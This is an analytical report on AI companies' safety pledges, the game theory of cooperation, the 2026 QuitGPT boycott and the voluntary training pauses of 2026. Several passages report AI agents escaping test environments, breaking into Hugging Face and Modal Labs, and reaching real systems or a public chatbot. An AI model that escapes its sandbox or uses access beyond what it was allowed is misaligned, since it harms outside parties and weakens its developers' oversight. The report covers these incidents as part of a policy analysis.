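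In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments and for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering strictly for biological dangers, and Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost the company a lot. But Amodei also writes in his essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the claim about second place.

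In Gan's model, one company's pause reduced the danger even though its rivals carried on. The model doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out the safety research that rivals might have copied from that company. But Anthropic would need to show that losing this influence on its rivals matters more than the danger that pausing would remove.

Game theory offers a better argument for conditional pledges. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, suppose company A promises to be careful whatever company B does. B gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast, so it chooses to be fast. Now suppose A promises to be careful only if B is, and can see B's choice before making its own. B now gets 3 by being careful and 1 by being fast, so it chooses to be careful. A conditional promise can therefore restrain a rival that would take advantage of an unconditional one.

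If company A pledges to be as careful as company B, the pledge works only if B believes A and A can see what B is doing. This becomes harder with more companies. If each promises only to match the least careful, one reckless company can release all the others from their promises. Anthropic feared that the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and pledges of this kind would help them do so.

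If two companies promise only to match each other's safety measures, they can also keep their promises with any level of precaution, including none. Such a pledge needs a minimum standard that applies whatever rivals do. Anthropic has kept one for chemical and biological misuse, by promising to maintain or improve its existing protections. It has no equally firm minimum for AI that could automate AI research.

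Conditional pledges also affect how much people trust other promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't. In Anthropic's defence, it is better for a company that no longer intends to keep a promise to say so in advance than to break it under pressure. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still binds a company when pausing would mean losing ground to rivals. If the company drops the promise as soon as losing ground seems likely, rivals and governments have little reason to rely on the next one.

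Mowshowitz also questions whether staying in front is worth it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy both its safety practices and its pursuit of superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks those practices are still woefully inadequate. Someone who thinks they are nearly good enough could reach the opposite conclusion.

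### When a false belief comes true

Suppose companies A and B each allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if the other has done so. Both companies' safeguards initially score 100 out of 100. A then wrongly concludes that B's score has fallen to 80.

The table compares three versions of this invented example. In one, each company matches the level of safeguards it thinks its rival has. In the other two, each stays 5 points above that level, up to 100, as OpenAI's condition about being "more protective" seems to require. B always sees A's safeguards correctly.

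| | Companies match, A is wrong once | Companies stay 5 above, A is wrong once | Companies stay 5 above, A always sees B as 20 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first change | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| B's response | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| A's next change | 80 | 95 | 75 |
| B's next response | 80 | 100 | 80 |

When the companies simply match each other, one mistake does permanent damage. A's belief was false when it acted, but it becomes true as soon as B responds. If A checks again, it will find B at 80 and think it was right all along. Neither company's rule gives it a reason to go back to 100.

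The 5-point margin corrects a single mistake. But if A keeps underestimating B by 20 points, B's score falls by 10 in each round, because the two companies' margins together make up only 10 of the 20 points. To stop the decline, each margin would have to be at least half of A's repeated error, or 10 points here. The example also assumes that companies can restore safeguards as easily as they remove them, but a company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded or stolen.

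False alarms could be common even if A has fairly good information. Suppose 10 of every 100 rivals have weakened their safeguards, and A correctly identifies 8 of them but also wrongly suspects 9 of the 90 careful ones. More than half of its suspicions are then false. If A acts only when a second, independent source with the same accuracy agrees, it will be wrong only about one in eight times it acts, but it will identify only 6.4 of the 10 careless rivals on average.

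OpenAI's conditions offer some protection of this kind. The company must confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce any adjustment publicly, so a rival it has wrongly accused can respond with evidence. But if OpenAI lowered its safeguards anyway, the rival would learn from the announcement that it could now do the same.

Doubt about a rival's safeguards has opposite effects on OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges. OpenAI can't use its adjustment clause if it can't tell whether a rival's safeguards are weak, so its requirements stay the same. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors doesn't apply if it can't tell whether their safeguards are strong. Two careful companies with Anthropic's pledge could therefore both be free to go ahead, without either holding a false belief, because neither could prove to the other that its safeguards were strong.

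Better evidence would make both pledges more useful. Nolan (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company. Their reports could show rivals that Anthropic's safeguards are intact. But Anthropic's own promises depend on what it knows about its rivals, so it would need similar reports on them. Evaluators could provide these without giving away trade secrets if every company let them in and allowed them to publish their findings.

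If the companies went further and agreed on safeguards or release dates, they might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), an article for the legal news service Law360, addresses this problem. According to Anthropic's policy, the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, possibly under national law. A company would then have to meet the standard even if it had doubts about its rivals.

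## Whether buyers can change what AI companies do

People who oppose binding rules on AI often argue that customers can restrain companies better than governments can. James Czerniawski, for example, told anyone who wants more caution to persuade customers and investors. The argument has some appeal because a buyer can leave a careless company in a day, while a law may take years to pass. People who disagree about risk can also buy from different companies.

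Customers can take the place of rules, though, only if they can tell which companies are careful, are willing to pay more or leave, and have a good alternative. Most of the harm also has to fall on the buyers themselves, since self-interest gives them no reason to protect outsiders. A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 provides some evidence on the first three conditions.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

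A loose coalition of activists started QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, for political reasons. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The organisers at first counted just over 17,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

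The QuitGPT campaign grew much larger after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. By 2 March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). It later raised that figure to 2.5 million, and by June to four million.

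These totals don't measure how many people cancelled, because they include people who only shared news of the boycott on social media. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports that the campaign adds up website signatures, social media shares and app data. Someone who signed, posted and deleted the app could therefore be counted three times.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* called the ChatGPT boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business". Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so even 2.5 million boycotters would be only about 0.3 percent of them. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a standard $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a quarter. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

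App data looked more dramatic. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), a post for the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. Almost four times as many people deleted the app as on Friday, but this figure doesn't measure the share of users who left. If one user in 2,000 deletes the app on a normal day, the same increase would mean about one in 500 did so that Saturday.

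ChatGPT also had 13 percent fewer daily users in the US that Saturday than on Friday, but only 2 percent fewer than a week earlier, so part of the drop may be normal for a weekend. Lee reported a 17 percent fall in visits to ChatGPT's website, but the dates in the post are a Sunday and a Monday, so this may also be partly a weekend effect.

The effect on Claude was easier to see. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday, up from 124th a month earlier. Its subscription revenue through the app rose 28 percent on Friday and another 25 percent on Saturday, a total of 60 percent. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large, so when daily users worldwide rose 10 percent for Claude and 3 percent for ChatGPT on Monday, ChatGPT gained roughly 18 times as many people.

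It is hard to say how long the boycott's effect lasted, because ChatGPT was already losing market share. Its share of daily US users fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent by February 2026, about 2.5 points a month, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had 750 million monthly users by early February, 100 million more than a quarter earlier.

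ChatGPT uninstalls were still rising on 3 March. But by June the app had passed one billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). That month its share of daily US app users rose for the first time in eleven months, although the number of those users fell by 1.7 percent, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, but any lasting damage was too small to distinguish from the earlier decline.

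### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did make a concession. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Singh, 2026, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*). He said the company was working with the Pentagon to make clear that its AI should not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under the revised terms, intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not rely on OpenAI's services. But OpenAI kept the contract, and the changes didn't address the complaints that had started the campaign, which were about Brockman's donations and the immigration agency.

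Research on earlier boycotts helps explain how such a small loss of customers could have this effect. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, found that American companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and when their reputation or sales had already been declining. QuitGPT attracted a lot of media attention, and ChatGPT's market share was already falling.

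OpenAI's reputation suffered more than its sales. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* reports that the research company Pulsar scored the public's view of OpenAI at 55.5 out of 100 before the deal and 49.3 afterwards, a drop of 6.2 points, while Anthropic's score rose 2.7 points, from 61.2 to 63.9.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman argued during the ChatGPT boycott that it could work, and he thinks the most effective boycotts are narrow, according to Newser's *Boycotting ChatGPT Could Actually Work* (2026). In an op-ed reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, he added that joining takes ten seconds and that OpenAI was on track to lose $14 billion that year. A company that depends on investors might well worry about losing subscribers even if their payments make little difference to its finances.

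But the timing doesn't prove that customers caused the change. Altman may also have been answering critics who had never paid for ChatGPT.

### Leaving one company for another

The QuitGPT boycott had little to do with how fast OpenAI develops AI or how well it tests its models. An unofficial copy of the campaign's website from February lists complaints about emotional dependence on chatbots, advertising and OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission. Speed comes up in a complaint that OpenAI wants to expand data centres quickly, whatever the effect on the environment and electricity prices. The campaign's condition for ending the boycott appears under the heading "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism".

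Bregman also made an accusation closer to AI safety, that OpenAI backed a $125 million lobbying campaign to put all AI rulemaking in the president's hands. People who boycott OpenAI for this reason are using their power as customers to influence the rules, which doesn't imply that customer pressure could replace rules.

Many boycotters also moved to Anthropic, which had just weakened one of its safety rules. It dropped its promise to pause training in the same week that it refused the Pentagon's demands. Digiday concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see" and not to "the fine print". An ordinary user can understand a refusal to help with mass surveillance from a headline, but has to read a long policy to learn when a company will delay a model.

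The Pentagon is also a customer, and it wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract by refusing. Even if every buyer could observe safety perfectly, some would pay a company to take less care. Customer pressure makes companies safer only if the buyers who want more caution are worth more to them than those who want less.

Switching also leaves the industry with about as much money as before. A person who cancels ChatGPT and subscribes to Claude moves revenue from one frontier developer to another. Some of that money then goes to Amazon and Google, which sell computing power to Anthropic. That same month, the business commentator Scott Galloway asked people to boycott ten companies, including Amazon and Google, in a separate campaign against the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2026).

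A boycott of the whole industry could reduce the money available for new models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for one in September 2026 in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He doubts that AI will cause human extinction but fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust to follow instructions. He responds to the objection that China would carry on by arguing that the United States should make a deal with it.

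This boycott is about safety, but joining it is much harder. A ChatGPT user can switch to Claude or Gemini and lose little, whereas someone who follows Marcus has to give up chatbots altogether. A boycott that is easy to join because rivals offer a similar product therefore does little to slow the industry.

Even moving between chatbots takes some effort. According to Apptopia, 86 percent of people use just one. They may be satisfied with it, or they may not want to lose what it has learned about them. Anthropic released a feature that imports these memories from other chatbots, which suggests that it saw the prospect of losing them as an obstacle to winning new users.

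Businesses can switch AI providers too, though not necessarily because of safety. In March 2026, 56 percent of organisations that pay for generative AI used Anthropic, up from 29 percent a year earlier, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Digiday. The dispute with the Pentagon was only days old then, so it can't explain much of that rise.

### Failures that customers notice

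Customers can still make AI safer in some respects. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, separated accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm outsiders, and frequent small failures from rare catastrophes. These examples are based on Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A chatbot gives a user bad advice | A model copies a stranger's copyrighted work |
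| **Large and rare** | An AI coding tool introduces a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes |

Competition works best in the top left-hand cell. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, which makes banks and other cautious customers slower to use them. A company that solved the problem would win a lot of business, so companies have a good reason to try even if no law requires it. In some of the economic models Trout reviewed, companies with very similar products may even spend too much on this kind of safety, because each hopes to take customers from the others.

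Customers can do much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because they can't learn much about the risk from a company's record. If one chatbot is wrong 1 percent of the time and another 2 percent, someone who asks each of them 1,000 questions will get about 10 wrong answers from the first and 20 from the second, which is enough to suspect a difference. But if one company has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.2 percent chance, their chances of getting through ten years without one are about 99 and 98 percent, so both will probably have clean records even though the second is twice as dangerous.

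Buyers can rely partly on a company's reputation for care to judge what they can't see. But the research Trout reviewed found that reputation works less well as competition increases. A company under pressure to show rapid growth also has little reason to spend money now on preventing harm that may not happen for many years.

In the bottom right-hand cell, the customer may not have bought anything yet. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No customer could have prevented the break-in by choosing a different product, though some might have left OpenAI afterwards.

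Trout argues that companies neglect rare catastrophes, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. Fewer experts answered "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research also included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this to mean that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That may be right, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, and it can't show that competition caused the neglect.

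Outside testers can reveal some hidden dangers to buyers. American car insurers fund an institute that crashes cars and publishes safety ratings, so buyers can judge a car's safety without understanding engineering or waiting for an accident. Insurers pay for this because safer cars reduce their claims, whichever manufacturer sells them. Trout thinks insurers could also set minimum precautions for AI companies, but expects the right kind of insurance to develop only if a law requires it.

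Crash tests work because engineers know what a crash looks like and can repeat it, but nobody can yet test in the same way whether a future model will escape human control. The Future of Life Institute's grades are the closest thing AI buyers have to a crash rating, and those grades depend partly on what companies choose to disclose.

### What buyers would pay for safety

The boycott can't show how much people would pay for safer AI, because joining it meant canceling a subscription, not paying more for a safer one.

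Suppose an AI company has 10 million subscribers, and a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. If that harm were spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's share would be 1.25 cents. Subscribers who think only of themselves would therefore pay up to that much each for the safeguard, or $125,000 a year in total.

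If the safeguard costs $10 million a year, subscribers would pay barely one percent of that out of self-interest, even though the safeguard is worth ten times its cost to the world. But the full cost is only $1 a year per subscriber, and many people would probably give that much to protect strangers, so the price need not be the main obstacle.

A subscriber who is asked to pay an extra dollar for a safeguard can't check whether the company spends it on the safeguard, or whether the safeguard works. He also knows that his own dollar makes almost no difference, so he may leave it to others to pay. A company that raises its price by a dollar to fund the safeguard may lose customers to a rival that advertises a model that answers faster.

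Researchers could test whether people would pay more for safer AI by offering them a choice between products that differ in price and in independently tested safety. The choices would need to involve real money, because people often overstate in surveys what they would pay. Surveys of general attitudes are a poor substitute, since most Americans think AI is moving too fast, yet ChatGPT and Gemini have continued to attract users.

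### The race to the top

In Amodei's account of the "race to the top", job candidates matter more than customers. He has recruited thousands of people to Anthropic, and says many joined because they admired some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers "sometimes" have the same effect.

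It makes sense that recruits would have more influence. An AI researcher can ask detailed questions at an interview and understand the answers, and may hear from friends whether a company does what it claims. Researchers can therefore judge safety practices that never affect the product, which most buyers can't. Companies also compete hard for a small number of top researchers, so losing a few is much more serious than losing a few chatbot users.

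But Amodei doesn't name the practices or say which companies adopted them, so outsiders can't check how strong the effect is. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals may then overestimate how much the practice matters for recruitment. He thinks the results are usually good anyway, since a company that adopts a useful precaution for a mistaken reason still has the precaution. The company might drop it later, though, if the precaution doesn't attract anyone.

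Recruitment also leaves out some of the people who worry most. People who think nobody should build frontier AI won't apply to Anthropic or its rivals, so no company loses them to a more careful competitor. Applicants may want better testing or more openness, but most presumably accept that the company will keep building stronger models. Hiring is therefore more likely to spread precautions compatible with rapid development than to make companies slow down.

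The Pentagon dispute is this report's best example of customers having the effect Amodei describes. Anthropic gave up a large contract, users rewarded it, and OpenAI moved towards one of Anthropic's conditions within days. But that condition concerned how the military could use existing models, so OpenAI could accept it without delaying a new one.

A company that wins staff and customers by being careful also gets better at building powerful AI. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the race to the top on safety also speeds up the race to build more powerful models. A rival that loses customers to Anthropic can copy its precautions or release a stronger model sooner, and customers will notice a stronger model much more easily than better precautions.

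## The voluntary slowdown of 2026

Customers did little to slow AI companies down, but in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and held back some models. Their chief executives also asked the rest of the industry to slow down. No law required any of this, so these months are the closest yet to a real test of whether competing AI companies can restrain themselves.

### A break-in and a petition

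In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out of a closed testing environment and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast development, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

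That month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that could follow.

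The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so even someone who thought a slowdown premature could agree, which may be why so many senior people signed. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the statement was hardly a protest by employees against their employers.

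John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can decide the outcome of an assurance game, because the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

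### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks and covered some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, and that it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

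Anthropic had accidents too. Four of its models reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic blamed an error that left the test environment connected to the internet during tests with an outside partner. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier environments in which its models practise tasks during reinforcement learning.

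These pauses show that companies in a close race could still take a few weeks for repairs. They are not evidence that the companies were free of competitive pressure, because a monopolist with a leaking test environment would also have stopped to repair it.

In September the companies began to talk about slowing down together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and heavy use of its new model, Astra, had led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training because it can use the chips to serve customers, but there is no evidence that this was OpenAI's reason.

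In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that a commercially driven race to the bottom could worsen its risks. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and backed Amodei's call to give independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

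OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, connects the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had reportedly found serious risks in testing, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026).

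Shelving a finished model costs a company more than delaying a training run, because it has already paid for the training, whereas chips set aside for a delayed run can do other work. But a model that its own developer can't trust is a poor product to sell to businesses, and OpenAI could have faced lawsuits for releasing one, so self-interest might have been enough to stop this launch.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It does not limit the speed of AI development, so Gan expected it to make the race somewhat safer but no slower.

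### The announcements of 30 November

Until then the companies had mostly stopped work after something went wrong. On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed its next model without any such incident. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

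Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It had also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged they would make up for part of the lost time.

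Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and to give people time to study each new model before it helps build the next.

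Researchers can keep using the previous model during those 14 days, so the wait delays Anthropic's research by less than two weeks. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 14 ÷ 1.2, or about 11.7, days with the new one, so the delay is about 2.3 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is seven days.

The rule therefore has more effect when a new model is a bigger step forward, which is when caution is most useful. But the delay can never exceed 14 days, however fast research becomes. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called even that "too fast", according to Common Dreams.

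A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they asked other leading developers to commit to the same. Under their proposal, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each capability threshold, starting with whether it could reliably monitor what its models do.

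OpenAI's proposal left open who would enforce the limits, and a limit also needs something to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other tests, building on an essay Pachocki had published on 22 November, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

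perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give the word "governance" a probability of 1/16. The first treats the word as one piece, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The second splits it into two pieces with a probability of 1/4 each, so its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better.

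Pachocki also conceded that perplexity doesn't measure improvements from other methods, such as having a model reason in steps before it answers. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders therefore can't verify them.

### Did rivals slow down?

Google seems to have kept releasing models in the weeks after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the need to slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which would be roughly one every ten days. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

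Anthropic kept launching models as well. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei announced only after these releases that general releases of new frontier models would wait until Anthropic was better at detecting misuse. OpenAI had shelved one model but was still competing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic had the best model available and would stay ahead at least until OpenAI released its next versions of Astra and Sol.

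Launches are a poor guide to the pace of training, though. Companies start pretraining models months before releasing them, so most of the models that came out in October and November were probably well advanced when Amodei wrote his September essay. If Anthropic starts a training run in January instead of November, customers will notice the delay in 2027. Google, Meta and xAI don't publish their training schedules, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has quietly delayed a run.

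Even a real delay of six weeks is small next to the recent acceleration. Tech Trenches reports that METR, an outside evaluator, spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times.

If a company normally starts a new model every 26 weeks, a six-week delay stretches one cycle to 32 weeks and slows progress during that cycle by 19 percent. To undo a doubling of speed, the company would have to stretch every cycle to 52 weeks. Anthropic's delay slows one cycle by less than 19 percent because its smaller research projects continue.

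### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, but it hasn't said by how much. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by pausing for six weeks.

In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through an earlier delay, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic also warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

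Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's next model will eventually bring in an extra $5 billion a quarter. If the model arrives six weeks late and customers wait for it, Anthropic loses about $2.3 billion. If a rival instead uses the delay to win a tenth of Anthropic's customers and keeps them for a year, Anthropic loses roughly $6.8 billion, three times as much, based on its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Most of the cost of a pause therefore depends on whether rivals pause too.

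Anthropic could survive either loss. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, Mowshowitz noted, and its share listing in November raised another $81.3 billion. A much longer pause would be harder to bear, because Anthropic has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power whether or not it has new models to sell.

### Was it meant for investors?

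Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. The blog Tech Trenches argues that warnings like his serve the company's marketing. Anthropic is the only source for the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see training begin in January. It also decides for itself when its security is good enough.

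Anthropic had already disclosed the delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for the listing. The prospectus included it among the risks to the business, and in November Amodei presented it as an example of responsible behaviour.

Anthropic probably did not invent the delay, as Tech Trenches concedes, because the prospectus mentions it and companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors. But according to NDTV, the reason given in the prospectus was to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Anthropic would want to do that for commercial reasons even if theft endangered nobody else. Amodei's essay adds a second reason, better alignment, which would benefit outsiders more.

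It is hard to infer from the share price what investors thought of the delay. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price in the week before 30 November, then rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The rise is very unlikely to have been a reaction to the delay, which investors had known about for a month. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares.

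Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to a product launch or a financial event. But Anthropic has so many of these events that most dates are close to one. From September to November, it launched models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Of the 91 days in that period, 70 were within eleven days of at least one of these events. Two essays published on random days in the period would have had about a 60 percent chance of both being that close to an event.

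The prospectus also fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic wanted to impress investors with its caution. Mowshowitz read it as playing down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not act alone to slow frontier development, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. About six weeks earlier, Amodei had told the public that the industry must slow down.

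The two positions are compatible if Anthropic will slow down a lot only when its rivals do. Its investors and the public can then both find something to like. The best evidence of its intentions will be what it does if its security still isn't good enough in January and a rival is about to overtake it.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In their 2019 paper, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield named five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trust that the others will cooperate, large shared gains if everyone does, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small advantage for one that rushes alone, and large shared losses if everyone rushes. In their formula from the first section, trust is p, the probability that a rival will be careful, and each of the other four is one of the payoffs.

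The table starts with the assurance game from that section and improves one payoff at a time by half a point. The last column shows how much trust a company then needs before being careful is its best choice.

| What changes | Both careful | Careful alone | Fast alone | Both fast | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Larger shared gains | 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
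| Lower exposure | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Smaller advantage | 4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |
| Larger shared losses | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 33% |

With all four changes at once, any trust at all is enough for cooperation. The conditions can therefore make up for one another, and companies that distrust each other might still cooperate if the other four conditions are good.

AI companies had little trust in each other in 2026. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said it had to make choices like its September pause without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Public statements helped a little, since each company now knows that the other claims to want a slowdown. But a company that planned to race would have reason to say the same, to get its rivals to slow down. Reports from outside evaluators would be better evidence of what a company is doing than its own statements.

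Shared losses look more promising, because a serious accident at one company could damage public trust in all of them, and the worst accidents would harm everyone. Pachocki, Amodei and Zhao all signed a statement about the danger of losing control of AI. If they meant it, the heads of research at several rival companies expect a reckless race to end badly for themselves too.

The companies would also share some of the gains from cooperation, since customers and governments would probably adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. It profits when Anthropic does well, so it has less reason than other rivals to want Anthropic to fall behind. But it also sells more computing power when Anthropic trains more models, which gives it a reason to prefer a fast race.

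The longer a company pauses, the more it risks falling behind. Anthropic can pause for six weeks and remain competitive, but if it paused alone for a year, it could lose its place among the leaders. Companies could limit this risk by slowing down in small steps, with each pausing for a few weeks and extending the pause only if the others follow. If they could detect cheating, a rival that cheated would gain a few weeks at most.

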